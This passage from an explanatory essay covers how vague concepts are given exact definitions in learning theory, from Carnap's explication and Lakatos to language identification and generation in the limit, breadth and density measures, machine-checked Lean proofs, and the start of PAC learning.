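# How Vague Concepts in Learning Theory Are Given Mathematical Definitions: Generalisation, Simplicity, Naturalness and Optimality

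## What does it mean to define a vague concept mathematically?

Learning theory is the mathematical study of how a person or a machine gets from particular cases to a general rule. Researchers in this field, and in the related theory of agents (systems that choose actions), started from ordinary words, such as when they say that a learner "generalises", a rule is "simple", a category is "natural" or a strategy is "optimal". These words have no exact meaning in everyday speech, but a proof needs one. So researchers replace each word, for a stated purpose, with a concept that has explicit rules of use. The philosopher Rudolf Carnap (1891–1970) called this kind of replacement *explication*, and his account is still the usual starting point.

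A small example shows why people define vague concepts mathematically. A program must label each three-bit string 0 or 1. The intended rule is that a string gets a 1 when it contains an odd number of ones. The trainer shows the program six of the eight possible strings with their correct labels and withholds 011 and 101. The program then labels all eight correctly, and Ada concludes that it has learned the rule. Ben opens the program and finds a table of the six examples, plus an instruction to answer 0 to anything else. The correct label for both withheld strings happens to be 0. Ben maintains that the program memorised its examples and labelled the other two correctly by luck.

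Ada and Ben agree on every fact about the program and have no strings left to test, but they lack a definition of "learned". Ada is right if it means labelling unseen strings correctly, and Ben is right if it means containing a procedure shorter than the list of examples. Ben might also take "learned" to mean that the program would have succeeded whichever two strings the trainer had withheld. The program does not meet that definition, because without 111 in its table it would wrongly answer 0 for that string. All three definitions can be made exact, and they describe different concepts.

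### The vocabulary of induction and agents

*Induction* is inference from cases one has seen to cases one has not. The six labelled strings are the *sample*. A *hypothesis* is a candidate rule, here any assignment of 0 or 1 to each of the eight strings, so there are 2⁸ = 256 hypotheses. The sample leaves 011 and 101 unlabelled, so 2² = 4 hypotheses fit it perfectly, one for each way of labelling those two strings. The sample alone gives no reason to prefer one of the four.

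A *probability distribution* gives each possibility a number between 0 and 1, with the numbers adding up to 1. Learning theorists use one distribution to describe how examples arise (say, each of the eight strings turns up with probability 1/8) and another, called a *prior*, to describe how likely a learner considers each hypothesis before seeing any data. Under a prior that treats all 256 hypotheses equally, the four that survive the sample end up with probability 1/4 each, and the learner is as unsure about 011 as it was at the start. If the prior instead gives half its weight to the odd-ones rule and spreads the other half evenly over the remaining 255 hypotheses, the odd-ones rule ends up with probability 255/258, or about 0.99, after the same six examples.

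A *function* pairs each input with one output. It is *computable* if some program, given any input, stops after finitely many steps with the right output. Ben's table and a program that counts ones compute the same function, so any difference Ben sees here between learning and memorising is a difference between programs. Every function on eight inputs is computable, because a program can look up each output in a table. Most functions on infinitely many inputs are not computable, because there are more functions than programs.

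At each step, an *agent* chooses an action and then receives an observation, and usually a reward, from its *environment*, the process outside it. A *policy* is a rule for choosing the next action based on the history so far. For a gambler facing two slot machines, the machines and their odds are the environment, and "stay with a machine until it loses, then switch" is a policy.

Definitions, conjectures and theorems also need to be kept apart. A *definition* fixes how to use a word, so it can be useless but not true or false. A *conjecture* is a claim put forward without a proof, and a *theorem* is a claim proved from stated definitions and assumptions. If success means labelling all eight strings correctly, it is a theorem that no learner who sees only six labels succeeds under every rule. Four rules fit those six labels, and whichever one the learner picks, it fails if the true rule is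 one of the other three. An example of a conjecture is that learners who pick the shortest program that fits the sample do better on the withheld strings than learners who pick a fitting rule at random. Nobody can prove or refute this without specifying how likely each rule is. It is false if all 256 rules are equally likely, because every learner then gets half of the withheld labels right on average, but it may be true if short rules are likelier.

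### Carnap's two steps and four criteria

Carnap introduced the term "explication" in 1945 and gave his fullest account of it in the first chapter of *Logical Foundations of Probability* (1950). He called the vague concept the *explicandum* and the exact concept that replaces it the *explicatum*. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Methodology*, Carnap drew partly on the mathematician Karl Menger's views about definitions and on Menger's definition of dimension in topology.

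The first step in explication is to clarify the explicandum, the vague concept, informally, with examples of uses the definition should and should not cover. When the logician Alfred Tarski defined truth in the 1930s, he meant "true" as in "true sentence", not as in "true friend". The second step is to specify the explicatum, the concept that replaces it, by a definition or other explicit rules. De Benedetto (2020), in *Explicating 'Explication' via Conceptual Spaces*, stresses that the result is more or less satisfactory for some task and never simply right or wrong. The explicandum is inexact, so there is no exact standard for the explicatum to match.

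Clarifying a word sometimes reveals that it covers two concepts. Carnap distinguished two things scientists might mean when they say that evidence "confirms" a hypothesis. Evidence E *absolutely* confirms hypothesis H if the probability of H given E, written P(H | E), exceeds some fixed threshold. E *incrementally* confirms H if P(H | E) is greater than P(H), the probability of H beforehand. With a threshold of 0.9, evidence that raises the probability of a hypothesis from 0.01 to 0.10 confirms it incrementally but not absolutely, while evidence that lowers the probability from 0.99 to 0.95 confirms it absolutely but not incrementally. Carl Hempel had derived from seemingly plausible assumptions about confirmation that every statement confirms every other. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Carnap attributed this absurd result to mixing the two concepts, since some of the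 assumptions concern absolute confirmation and others concern incremental confirmation.

Carnap listed four criteria for a good explicatum, all of them matters of degree, which can be illustrated with warmth, one of his standard examples. People start with "warm", which sorts things into two groups, then move to "warmer than", which puts them in order, and finally to temperature, which gives each a number. Here too, the concept has to be clarified before it is replaced. Pinder (2017), *On Strawson's critique of explication as a method in philosophy*, suggests in a note that "warm" may name both a property of objects and a sensation, and temperature replaces only the property.

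*Similarity* means that people can use the explicatum in most cases where they used the explicandum. People who judge by touch which of two baths is warmer usually get the same answer as a thermometer gives. Carnap did not require a close match, and temperature distinguishes objects 0.04 °F apart, which no one can tell apart by touch. *Exactness* means that explicit rules govern the explicatum's use within a system of scientific concepts. In *Explication as a Method of Conceptual Re-engineering*, Brun (2015) identifies several demands in this requirement: the rules should be unambiguous and free of contradiction, and the explicatum should be no vaguer than the explicandum. He treats the ability to make fine distinctions, such as a difference of 0.04 °F, as a separate virtue.

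*Fruitfulness* means that the explicatum appears in many general laws, or in many theorems if it is a logical concept. With the everyday word "warm", one can say little more than that warm air takes up more room, whereas with temperature one can state that the volume of a thin gas at constant pressure is proportional to its absolute temperature. *Simplicity* concerns the form of the definition and of the laws, and Carnap used it only to choose between explicata that do about equally well on the other criteria. It differs from the simplicity of the hypotheses a learner considers.

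### When similarity and fruitfulness conflict

The criteria mostly agree for temperature, but not for *fish*, another of Carnap's examples. The everyday concept once covered whales. Zoologists replaced it with a concept that Carnap called *piscis*, which Brun simplifies to "cold-blooded aquatic vertebrate". Carnap wrote that the two concepts "do not even approximately coincide". Zoologists excluded whales, which had been clear cases of fish rather than borderline ones, because they could state more laws about the new category.

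Dutilh Novaes and Reck (2015), in *Carnapian explication, formalisms as cognitive tools, and the paradox of adequate formalization*, argue that this conflict is general. People learn something new from an explicatum only where it departs from the explicandum, but it counts as an explicatum of *that* concept only to the extent that the two are similar. They insisted on calling this a "paradox" after a referee suggested that it is a trade-off between criteria, but the weaker description seems sufficient. Physicists gained a great deal from temperature while keeping most of the ordering that people already felt by touch, so the conflict is much milder there than for fish. Österblom (2025), in *Broadening Explication*, proposes a division that also eases the conflict, in which similarity and explicit rules are part of what makes something an explication at all, while fruitfulness, simplicity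 and several other virtues make it a good one. On that view, one needs enough similarity and can then look for as much fruitfulness as possible.

An explicatum is similar enough to its explicandum if it can be used in place of the explicandum in the contexts that matter. Comparing the things that fall under each concept doesn't settle whether it can. Brun points out that mathematicians have identified the number two with both {{∅}} and {∅, {∅}}, where ∅ is the set with no members, and either works even though they are different sets. The philosopher W. V. O. Quine's example, described in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Explication*, is the ordered pair. A definition of ordered pairs has to meet one condition, that (x, y) = (z, w) exactly when x = z and y = w. The mathematician Kazimierz Kuratowski defined (x, y) as the set {{x}, {x, y}}. Then (1, 2) is {{1}, {1, 2}} and (2, 1)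 is {{2}, {1, 2}}, which differ because only the first contains {1}. The definition meets the condition in general, which is enough for most mathematical purposes.

Brun builds a recipe on this, in which one writes down the conditions before the definition and checks the definition against them afterwards. A definition of hardness for minerals, for example, should make diamond harder than most other minerals and talc not hard at all. "Harder than" should be transitive (if x is harder than y and y than z, then x is harder than z), it should never hold in both directions, and the test should be easy to carry out. The proposed definition is that x is harder than y if x scratches y and leaves a visible mark. This largely meets the conditions, though some minerals resist scratching more on one face than on another. The order matters because people can't notice that a definition fails a condition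 they haven't stated.

### Does an exact concept change the subject?

The Oxford philosopher P. F. Strawson thought that Carnap's method does not solve philosophical problems, because those problems concern concepts in everyday use, such as knowledge or identity. In a 1963 volume on Carnap, he wrote that to lay down rules for an exact scientific concept "is not to solve the typical philosophical problem, but to change the subject". He compared it to offering a physiology textbook to someone who says, with a sigh, that he wishes he understood the human heart. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy draws a further difficulty from his paper. To show that the exact concept bears on the original problem, someone has to describe the original concept accurately, and a person who can do that may not need the exact one.

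Carnap replied that there is no sharp line between everyday and scientific language, and that people who think they know how to use an everyday word often deceive themselves. He said that Zeno's paradoxes came from misinterpreting ordinary expressions for motion. In *Explication, Description and Enlightenment*, Schroeder and Preston (2019) side with Strawson. They answer that it was a philosopher who misinterpreted those expressions, and that people who talk of moving carts are not confused. They also argue that a concept is not defective just because it fails to settle a strange case. If a machine turned one person into two exact copies, the everyday concept of personal identity would not settle which copy is the original, but nobody needs it to in ordinary life.

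In a 2007 defence of Carnap, Patrick Maher suggested replacing a puzzling sentence with an exact counterpart, settling whether the counterpart is true, and using the result as a guide to the original. The attempt may expose an ambiguity, and a proof of the exact sentence may carry over to the original. Schroeder and Preston object that if the exact and vague concepts differ a lot, the proof does not carry over, and if they differ only a little, one could have argued about the original sentence directly. The second half of this objection is too hasty, because Ada and Ben would hardly have noticed that "learned" covers several concepts without trying to define it. Schroeder and Preston grant that such a detour can have heuristic value, but think it need not be published. That is poor advice for mathematicians, because they go on to prove theorems about the exact concept that they could not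 state about the vague one.

Both sides have made concessions. Strawson did not object to exact concepts for scientific purposes, and he allowed that comparing an everyday concept with an exact one can help clarify it. Brun accepts that explication is the wrong method for studying an everyday concept itself, and that it can go wrong elsewhere. For example, the botanical definition of a berry includes bananas and aubergines but excludes strawberries, so it is not useful for cooking. He proposes stating in advance which departures from ordinary use are acceptable for the task. Dutilh Novaes and Reck concede that exactness has no evident value in itself and must be justified by fruitfulness. In *Explication of Inductive Probability*, Maher (2010) defends Carnap's formula for inductive probability, but claims only that the exact concept can serve some of the purposes of the vague one. Pinder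 considers "changes the subject" an unfair summary of Strawson's critique and argues that the full critique survives the published replies.

Strawson's concession to science covers much, but not all, of learning theory. If Ada wants to know how often the program will err on strings drawn in a certain way, she can state her purpose without the word "learned", and a definition based on error rate serves that purpose completely. If Ben wants to know whether the program *understands* oddness, a theorem about error rates does change the subject. So it seems best to consider whether the objection applies to each definition separately, in light of its purpose. Whether every useful vague concept has an exact counterpart is a separate question.

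### Generalise, simple, natural, optimal

A learner *generalises* if it does well on cases it has not seen. Ordinary speakers don't specify which cases these are, how they arise, how well the learner must do on them or how certain its success must be. For example, a program built like Ben's table generalises if the new cases are 011 and 101, but not if they include 111.

Calling a rule *simple* may mean that it is short to state, that it is quick to compute or that it has few adjustable parts, and a rule can have one of these properties without the others. Even shortness depends on the language. "An odd number of ones" is a short phrase in English, but for three bits the same rule takes four entries in a language that can only list the combinations that get a 1.

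Most people would call *dog* a *natural* category, but not *dog or teapot*. The obvious explanation is that dogs resemble one another, but this relies on similarity, which Quine (1969) observed is familiar yet hard to define in logical terms. If we define similar things as those that have many properties in common, we still have to decide what counts as a property.

*Optimal* means best, but the word doesn't specify which policies are being compared, in which environments or by what measure. Suppose one of the gambler's policies earns 60 whatever the odds on the machines, while another earns 100 under one set of odds and nothing under the only other possible set. The first policy is better in the worst case, but the second is better on average for anyone who gives the favourable odds a probability above 0.6.

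## How do definitions, conjectures and proofs correct one another?

In Brun's recipe for explication, one writes down the conditions, proposes a definition and then checks it. Mathematicians seldom finish in one pass, because they may notice an important condition only when they try to prove a theorem. The philosopher Imre Lakatos (1922–1974) described this process of revision in *Proofs and Refutations*, a classroom dialogue about the history of a single formula. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Philosophy of Mathematical Practice* (2026) lists his approach as one of the origins of the branch of philosophy that studies how mathematicians work.

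The formula concerns polyhedra, which are solids with flat faces. Leonhard Euler noticed in the 1750s that V − E + F = 2, where V, E and F are the numbers of corners, edges and faces. A cube, for example, gives 8 − 12 + 6 = 2. Augustin-Louis Cauchy's later proof starts by removing a face, stretching the rest of the surface flat, and drawing diagonals until every face is a triangle. Each diagonal adds one edge and one face, so V − E + F stays the same. The next step is to remove triangles from the outside one by one. Each removal takes away either an edge and a face, or two edges, a corner and a face, so the total still doesn't change. The last triangle gives 3 − 3 + 1 = 1, and adding back the face removed at the start brings the total to 2.

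A picture frame with bevelled bars is a counterexample. It has 16 corners, 32 edges and 16 faces, and 16 − 32 + 16 = 0 instead of 2. One response is to change the definition of a polyhedron to exclude the frame, which saves the formula but looks arbitrary. Another is to keep the definition and restrict the claim to convex solids (those without dents or holes), which is safe but leaves out many solids that obey the formula. Lakatos preferred to find the step of the proof that fails for the frame. The stretching step fails, because a frame with one face removed will not lie flat. The theorem then covers the solids whose surface can be stretched flat after a face is removed, a category few people would have thought to define before they had the proof.

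Even the count of 0 depends on how a face is defined. If the top and bottom of the frame are flat, one might count each as a single ring-shaped face. The total is then 16 − 24 + 10 = 2, so the formula happens to hold unless the definition of a face excludes rings.

### Learning a language in the limit

The definition of learning a language from examples has gone through this cycle several times since Mark Gold proposed one in 1967. In his setting a *language* is any set of strings. The strings over an alphabet can be numbered, so a set of integers can stand in for a language. The learner is given a finite or infinite list of candidate languages. An adversary secretly picks one of them as the target, K, and shows its members one at a time. The adversary can choose any order and repeat members, but must eventually show every one. After each example the learner guesses a language from the list.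 The learner *identifies K in the limit* if, from some step on, every guess is K. It is never told whether a guess is right, and it need not be able to tell when its guesses have settled on K.

In one collection of languages, L_i consists of all the negative integers and 1, 2, …, i, for each positive integer i, and L_∞ consists of all the non-zero integers. A learner who always guesses L_m, where m is the largest positive number shown so far, identifies every L_i but never settles when the target is L_∞. A learner who always guesses L_∞ identifies only L_∞.

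No learner does better, as an argument in Gold's style proves. Suppose a learner identifies every L_i. The adversary shows 1 and then −1, −2, −3 and so on. If this continued for ever it would be a complete presentation of L_1, so at some step the learner must guess L_1. At that point the adversary shows 2 and carries on with further negative numbers until the learner guesses L_2, then shows 3, and so on. In the end the adversary has shown every non-zero integer, so the target was L_∞ all along, but the learner has made infinitely many wrong guesses. It therefore fails to identify L_∞. The argument places no limit on the learner's computing power. (Hilary Putnam had used a related diagonal argument against mechanical induction a few years earlier.)

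Dana Angluin showed in 1988 that a collection no learner can identify in Gold's sense remains unidentifiable when the examples are drawn at random instead of chosen by an adversary. For every learner, there is a distribution of examples under which, with probability at least 1/3, the learner does not settle on a correct answer. However, a list may contain the same language twice, and under her definition a learner that switches forever between two correct names has not settled. *On the Limits of Language Generation* (Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas, 2024) strengthened the result by showing that, with the same probability, the learner names a wrong language infinitely often.

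In 1980 Angluin had restricted the claim in the way Lakatos recommended, by identifying what the impossibility proof depends on. The proof works because, whatever finite part of L_∞ the adversary has shown, some smaller language in the collection still fits. Angluin's condition rules this out by requiring every language L in the collection to have a finite subset T, its *tell-tale set*, such that no other language in the collection contains T and lies entirely inside L. In the example, {i} is a tell-tale set for L_i, because every language in the collection that contains i contains all of L_i. L_∞ has no tell-tale set, because if m is the largest positive number in a proposed set T, then L_m contains T and is smaller than L_∞.

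When the condition holds, the learner can guess the first language on the list that fits the examples and whose tell-tale set has already appeared in full. The target K will eventually qualify. Suppose an earlier language L keeps qualifying forever. Then L contains all of K, since otherwise some example would rule it out, and K contains L's tell-tale set. By the condition, K is not a proper subset of L, so the two are equal. A learner that is a computer program also needs a method for listing the tell-tale sets. Charikar and Pabbaraju (2024), in *Exploring Facets of Language Generation in the Limit*, note that Angluin proved that the existence of these sets is not enough for such a learner.

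So there is an exact condition for which collections can be identified, but few interesting collections meet it. Even the collection of regular languages, the sets of strings that a machine with a fixed, finite memory can recognise, does not. The other option was to change what counts as success. PAC learning, for example, requires only a hypothesis that is probably approximately correct.

### Generating instead of identifying

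*Language Generation in the Limit* (Kleinberg and Mullainathan, 2024) kept Gold's adversary but replaced the learner with a *generator*, which prints one string at each step. It *generates from K in the limit* if, from some step on, every string it prints belongs to K and has not yet appeared among the examples. All the languages have to be infinite, or the generator would run out of new strings. In the example above, a generator that always prints an unused negative number succeeds from the first step, whichever language is the target. It never identifies the target, and by Gold's argument no method can be guaranteed to do so.

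Kleinberg and Mullainathan proved that some generator succeeds on every countable collection of infinite languages, meaning every collection that can be written as a list L_1, L_2, L_3, … The negative-number generator suggests the general method of printing a string that belongs to every language consistent with the examples, but such a string may not exist. Suppose each language is an infinite sequence of equally spaced numbers, such as 5, 8, 11, …, plus any finite set of stray numbers. Every example so far might be a stray, so no new number is certain to belong to the target. Another method is to print from the first language on the list that fits, moving on only when an example rules it out. This method can get stuck on a wrong language. If the list begins with L_∞ and the target is L_3, no example will ever rule out L_∞, and the generator may go on printing 7, 8 and 9.

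They call a language on the list *critical* at a given step if it fits the examples so far and lies inside every earlier language on the list that also fits. In their solution, the generator at step t takes the last critical language among the first t and prints an unused string from it.

Suppose the list is L_∞, L_1, L_2, L_3, … and the first four examples are −1, 3, −4 and 1. Of the first four languages, only L_∞ and L_3 fit these examples. L_∞ is critical because it comes first, and L_3 is critical because it lies inside L_∞. The generator therefore prints a member of L_3, such as 2 or −2. This is safe whether the target is L_3, L_8 or L_∞, since L_8 and L_∞ both contain L_3.

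The general proof needs two observations. First, K becomes critical at some step and stays critical. Only finitely many languages precede K on the list, and for each one that does not contain all of K, the adversary must eventually show a string that rules it out. From then on, every earlier language that still fits contains K. Second, each critical language is contained in the critical languages before it. Once K is critical and under consideration, the last critical language under consideration is therefore either K or a subset of K. Every string in that language is valid, so the generator doesn't need to know which language is K. A program can do this if it can test whether a given string belongs to a given language on the list, because it can compare ever longer finite portions of the languages instead of whole languages.

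The phrase "in the limit" is also vague, because "eventually" might depend on the target, on the order of the examples or on neither. Kleinberg and Mullainathan's generator may take arbitrarily long if the order is unlucky. Charikar and Pabbaraju found a different generator that succeeds on every countable collection after a number of distinct examples that depends only on the target and the collection. It requires more information, namely whether the languages in a given finite group have infinitely many strings in common. They proved that some such information is necessary, since a program that can only test whether individual strings belong to a language cannot give this guarantee even for some collections of two languages.

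### What breadth might mean

The definition of success in the positive theorem ignores how much of the target language a generator covers. A generator that prints −1, −2, −3, … for ever counts as successful when the target is L_∞, although it never prints a positive number. Most people would hesitate to say that it had learned the language, so the explicatum differs somewhat from the explicandum. Kleinberg and Mullainathan saw this problem in their own method, which may draw on thinner and thinner subsets of K. They compared it to *mode collapse*, in which a generative model produces only a few kinds of output, and compared the invalid strings of the early steps to *hallucination*. They asked whether a generator must give up breadth to gain validity, and others had to define breadth to answer the question.

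In *On the Limits of Language Generation*, Kalavasis and colleagues let the generator offer a set of strings at each step, as if training stopped there and the system went on producing text. The generator has *exact breadth* if this set eventually consists of all the members of K that have not appeared as examples, and nothing else. In the running example, Gold's adversary prevents exact breadth. It shows members of L_1 until the generator offers exactly the rest of L_1, then introduces 2 and waits until the generator offers exactly the rest of L_2, and so on. The complete presentation is of L_∞, but at infinitely many steps the generator offers a set that omits almost all the positive numbers.

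Their first theorem covered every collection that no learner can identify, but only generators for which a program can decide whether a given string is in the offered set. These include any system that writes text one token at a time, as large language models do. The proof needed this restriction because it turned a generator with exact breadth into a learner that compares the generator's set with each language. Among the nested critical languages, K is the last one that contains everything the generator can produce, so the learner can use this comparison to pick out K. Charikar and Pabbaraju then proved that exact breadth is impossible for any generator, but only for particular collections, one of them almost the mirror image of the running example. *On Characterizations for Language Generation* (Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas, 2024) removed both limits by proving that a generator with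 exact breadth exists for a collection if and only if a learner can identify that collection in the limit.

Generation with exact breadth is possible for the same collections of languages as identification, although it had seemed to be an intermediate requirement between generation and identification. The proof shows that this is because a set of strings can exactly match only one language, so producing exactly the right strings reveals which language it is.

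Two weaker definitions allow finitely many errors. *Approximate breadth* requires the generator's set to eventually lie inside K, but the set may omit finitely many members of K. What Charikar and Pabbaraju call *exhaustive generation* allows finitely many wrong strings in the generator's future output, but the examples, its past output and its future output must together cover all of K. Both groups found that a generator can meet these definitions exactly when the collection satisfies a weaker form of Angluin's condition. Each language L still needs a finite set T, but a smaller language in the collection may contain T as long as it lacks only finitely many members of L.

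Charikar and Pabbaraju describe a collection that separates the definitions. It contains the set of all integers and, for each integer i, the set of all integers except i. No learner can identify it, because any finite set of examples leaves some integer unseen, and the target may or may not contain that integer. A generator that ignores its examples and prints 0, −1, 1, −2, 2, … is still exhaustive, since it makes at most one mistake. If at step t the generator offers all integers further than t from zero, it also achieves approximate breadth, but exact breadth is impossible for this collection.

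The running example fails even the weaker condition, which allows finite error, because every L_m lacks infinitely many members of L_∞. The regular languages fail it too. This makes the negative result much more convincing than the theorem about exact breadth alone, because the result no longer depends on requiring perfection.

The generator that offers all integers further than t from zero never stops changing its set. Kalavasis and colleagues call a generator *stable* if its set eventually stops changing, and they proved that stable generators with approximate breadth exist only for identifiable collections. The collection with one missing integer shows why. The adversary holds back some integer until the generator's set excludes it, then shows it and holds back another, and so on through infinitely many integers. In the end it shows every integer. If the generator's set stops changing,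 it excludes the infinitely many integers held back after that, so it lacks approximate breadth. Requiring stability therefore removes the whole advantage of the weaker definition.

One can also change the evidence. In their first paper, Kalavasis and colleagues showed that exact breadth is possible for every countable collection if the learner also sees strings labelled as not belonging to K. In the running example, the learner guesses L_∞ until it sees a positive number with that label, and it can eventually identify the target from the smallest such number.

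### Counting how much of the language appears

Jon Kleinberg and Fan Wei proposed in 2025 to measure breadth by a fraction, so that a generator may leave out infinitely many strings and still receive credit. The generator goes back to printing one string per example. Let O be the set of all strings it ever prints, and let k₁, k₂, k₃, … be the members of K in some fixed order, for instance from the most to the least important. Panigrahi, Wei and Zhang (2026), in *Hallucination Rates in Language Generation*, write the *lower density* of O in K as

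μ_low(O, K) = lim inf (n → ∞) |O ∩ {k₁, …, k_n}| / n.

The fraction is the share of the first n strings that the generator prints at some time. The lower limit is the level below which this share does not keep falling by any fixed amount as n grows. (The *upper density* replaces it with the highest level to which the share keeps returning, so a generator can score well with occasional bursts of good coverage.)

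Kleinberg and Mullainathan's generator has lower density 0 on some collections. *Dense Language Generation Made Simple* (Cai, Li, Shen and colleagues, 2026) reports that Kleinberg and Wei's first method guaranteed 1/8. *Validity, Sparse Holes, and Breadth in Language Generation* (Kleinberg and Wei, 2026) reports that they later raised this to 1/2 for every countable collection and that no higher guarantee is possible. This limit holds even if the generator knows the target language K, because the adversary can keep showing the earliest unused string, so the generator gets only about every second one. A generator that prints C strings per example can reach C/(C + 1).

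In the running example, a short rule reaches a lower density of 1/2. The rule pairs 1 with 2, 3 with 4 and so on, and likewise −1 with −2 and −3 with −4. When a number first appears among the examples, the generator prints its partner if that is still unused, and otherwise prints any unused negative number. If the target is L_i, the generator makes at most one mistake, which is printing i + 1 when i is odd. If the target is L_∞, every number eventually appears among the examples, so the generator prints at least one member of each pair. Its output therefore has a lower density of at least 1/2 in the order 1, −1, 2, −2, ….

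The generator that prints only negative numbers does worse. In the same order, an adversary who shows mostly negative numbers can limit its density in L_∞ to 1/4. In an order where negative numbers become ever rarer, its density is 0. Lower density is therefore defined only relative to an ordering of the strings, which the definition of a language does not specify.

| Requirement | Collections for which it is possible | Negatives plus 1 to i, and all non-zero integers | All integers, and all but one |
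|---|---|---|---|
| Identification | Those that meet Angluin's condition | No | No |
| Generation | All countable collections | Yes | Yes |
| Exact breadth | The identifiable ones | No | No |
| Approximate breadth or exhaustive generation | Those that meet the weaker condition | No | Yes |
| Lower density 1/2 | All countable collections | Yes | Yes |

### Gaps that an average hides

A generator can have a high density and still miss long stretches of the language K. Suppose it prints everything except a run of k strings starting at position 10^k, for each k. The missing share of the first n strings tends to 0 as n grows, so the lower density is 1, but the gaps grow without limit. If neighbouring strings deal with the same topic, the generator omits whole topics. Kleinberg and Wei therefore turned to *lower Banach density*, which is based on the lowest share printed in any window of consecutive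 members of K, wherever it lies, in the limit as the windows get longer. In this example it is 0.

The universal guarantee no longer holds under this definition. *Validity, Sparse Holes, and Breadth in Language Generation* showed that for some countable collections, every eventually valid generator must leave arbitrarily large regions nearly empty. *Characterizing Local Breadth in Language Generation* (Kleinberg and Wei, 2026) determined exactly how much local coverage is possible for each target when the strings lie along a line.

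The loss comes from chains of languages K = L_0 ⊋ L_1 ⊋ … ⊋ L_r (the subscripts here number the steps of the chain), where each language properly contains the next. The adversary starts by showing only members of the smallest language, L_r, until the generator confines itself to that language, as it must in case L_r is the target. The adversary then shows a string from the next layer out, and so on back to K. Each time, the adversary has already taken the first string of the new layer before the generator can safely print from it. If D_i is a layer, meaning the strings of L_i that are not in L_{i+1} (or all of L_r, for the last one), the generator can count on this share of a window J:

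p = (1/|J|) · Σ_i ⌊|D_i ∩ J| / 2⌋,

where ⌊x⌋ means x rounded down. In a window of six strings that all belong to one layer, it gets 3 of the 6. If the window has three strings from each of two layers, it gets 1 + 1 = 2. If the six strings come from six different layers, it gets none.

A long chain matters only if the adversary can keep the smaller languages consistent with the examples. In the running example it can't do this for long, because once i has appeared, nothing smaller than L_i fits. The pairing rule prints at least one number from every pair, and so about half of every long window, so it does equally well under the stricter definition here. Kleinberg and Wei's difficult collections have a language L_q for every rational number q between 0 and 1, arranged so that any finite set of examples from L_q also fits some language with a slightly smaller q. The adversary can then build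 a chain as long as the window. By adjusting the layers, Kleinberg and Wei obtained every value from 0 to 1/2 as the exact optimum for some target. They also proved that one generator attains the best possible value for every target in a collection.

That last result fails when the strings are points in a plane or a higher-dimensional space and the windows are boxes. This case is interesting because language models represent text as lists of numbers, which are points in such a space. Kleinberg and Wei describe a collection with one special language. One generator guarantees a local density of 1/4 for that language, and another guarantees 1/2 for each of the others. But if a single generator guarantees x for the special language and y for each of the others, then x + y is at most 1/2, because tall boxes and wide boxes compete for the same outputs. So someone has to decide which targets matter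 most before asking for the broadest generator.

The later definitions seem to do better on Carnap's criterion of similarity, since a generator with large gaps is not broad in any ordinary sense. It's harder to say that one definition is best. Someone who cares about the most common sentences has good reason to prefer the average taken over a ranking, and someone who cares about neglected topics, the local measure.

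### Machines in the cycle

Kleinberg and Wei's paper on local breadth also describes in some detail what machines now contribute to such work. To exclude degenerate boxes in higher dimensions, they count only boxes that contain enough members of K relative to their volume V. Their own approach needed a threshold that grew like a high power of log V. ChatGPT suggested replacing a linear term in one inequality with a nonlinear one and supplied a proof that a suitable function exists. This lowered the threshold to log^(1+τ)(2 + V) for any τ > 0, which is only slightly more than the logarithm. Kleinberg and Wei call this a key observation and say they checked the mathematical arguments carefully.

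The results were also checked by machine in Lean, a programming language for writing definitions, statements and proofs. Lean's *kernel*, a small program, verifies every step. With help from Claude and ChatGPT, two separately organised efforts, one run by the authors and one by Daniel Zhou, produced Lean proofs of the paper's 64 distinct numbered results, including the one that ChatGPT proved. Kleinberg and Wei report that the proofs have no gaps and add no unusual axioms. The two efforts are not fully independent, since Zhou's reused two auxiliary components from the other. The Lean proofs need not follow the written ones line by line.

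The kernel verifies that a formal statement follows from formal definitions, but it cannot verify that those definitions match the paper's. If someone writing the Lean version forgot the rule that a generator may not print a string it has already seen, a generator could copy each example, never make a mistake and cover the whole language. The kernel would then accept a proof that full breadth is always possible. AI-assisted audits compared the Lean statements with the paper, and the authors reviewed only selected ones. These checks provide weaker evidence than the kernel does, and they cover the step where a vague concept becomes an exact one. That step is also the easiest for a person to check, because the paper has only 14 numbered definitions, 13 of which have Lean versions.

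It is less clear whether machines can supply the definitions themselves. Asvin G. (2026), in *On the Mechanical Creation of Mathematical Concepts*, builds on Lakatos's view that concepts evolve in the course of proving, and defines a concept as anything that reshapes the search for a solution. His example is a chessboard with two opposite corners removed. Each failed attempt to cover the remaining 62 squares with dominoes rules out only one arrangement. Colouring the squares shows immediately that no arrangement works, because each domino covers one square of each colour and the board now has 30 of one and 32 of the other.

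Asvin G. calls colouring an *explicit* concept because it makes a new kind of step available, whereas an *implicit* concept only changes which of the existing steps one tries first. He argues that current systems, including large language models and AlphaProof, which searches for proofs in Lean, keep their concepts fixed while they work on a single problem. He offers this as an analysis of how the systems work and reports no experiment.

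ChatGPT's contribution to the work on local breadth seems to fit his description. It improved an estimate inside a framework that people had built, and Kleinberg and Wei do not credit it with the choice of density as a measure or with any of their definitions. But a single case is little evidence of what such systems cannot do. A proper test would need problems whose key concept is absent from the training data, which probably rules out the chessboard for any large language model. It would also need a stricter definition of "concept". The nonlinear term qualifies under a generous reading of Asvin G.'s definition, because it led to a proof that the authors had not found without it.

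## What does it mean to generalise from examples?

Gold's learner must identify the right language exactly, and no one can calculate in advance how many examples it will need. The standard definition in machine learning allows a small error and a small chance of failure, but it requires that the number of examples needed can be calculated in advance. Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis laid the statistical groundwork in 1971 by working out when the frequencies of many events in a sample are all close to their probabilities.

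The computer scientist Leslie Valiant hoped that an exact model of learning would do for learning what exact models of calculation had done for computability. *A Theory of the Learnable* (Valiant, 1984) gives the example of an urn containing marbles of several types. Someone who draws marbles at random may never draw a rare type, and may also have an unlucky run of draws. But if there are ten types, in any proportions, 2,921 draws give a more than 99% chance of finding types that together make up at least 99% of the marbles.

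### Risk, uniform convergence and PAC learning

Suppose a learner has to label inputs 0 or 1. In the usual framework, as Sterkenburg (2024), in *Statistical Learning Theory and Occam's Razor*, presents it, an unknown distribution D produces pairs (x, y) of an input and its label. The examples are *independent and identically distributed* (i.i.d.), which means that every example, in training and afterwards, comes from D and none affects the others. The *true risk* of a rule h is its probability of mislabelling a new example, and its *empirical risk* is its error rate on a sample S of m examples:

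L_D(h) = P[h(x) ≠ y] for (x, y) from D,

L_S(h) = (number of examples in S that h mislabels) / m.

True risk matches what Ada meant by "learned". Her program labels all eight three-bit strings correctly, so its true risk is 0 under every distribution, even though it got two of them right by luck.
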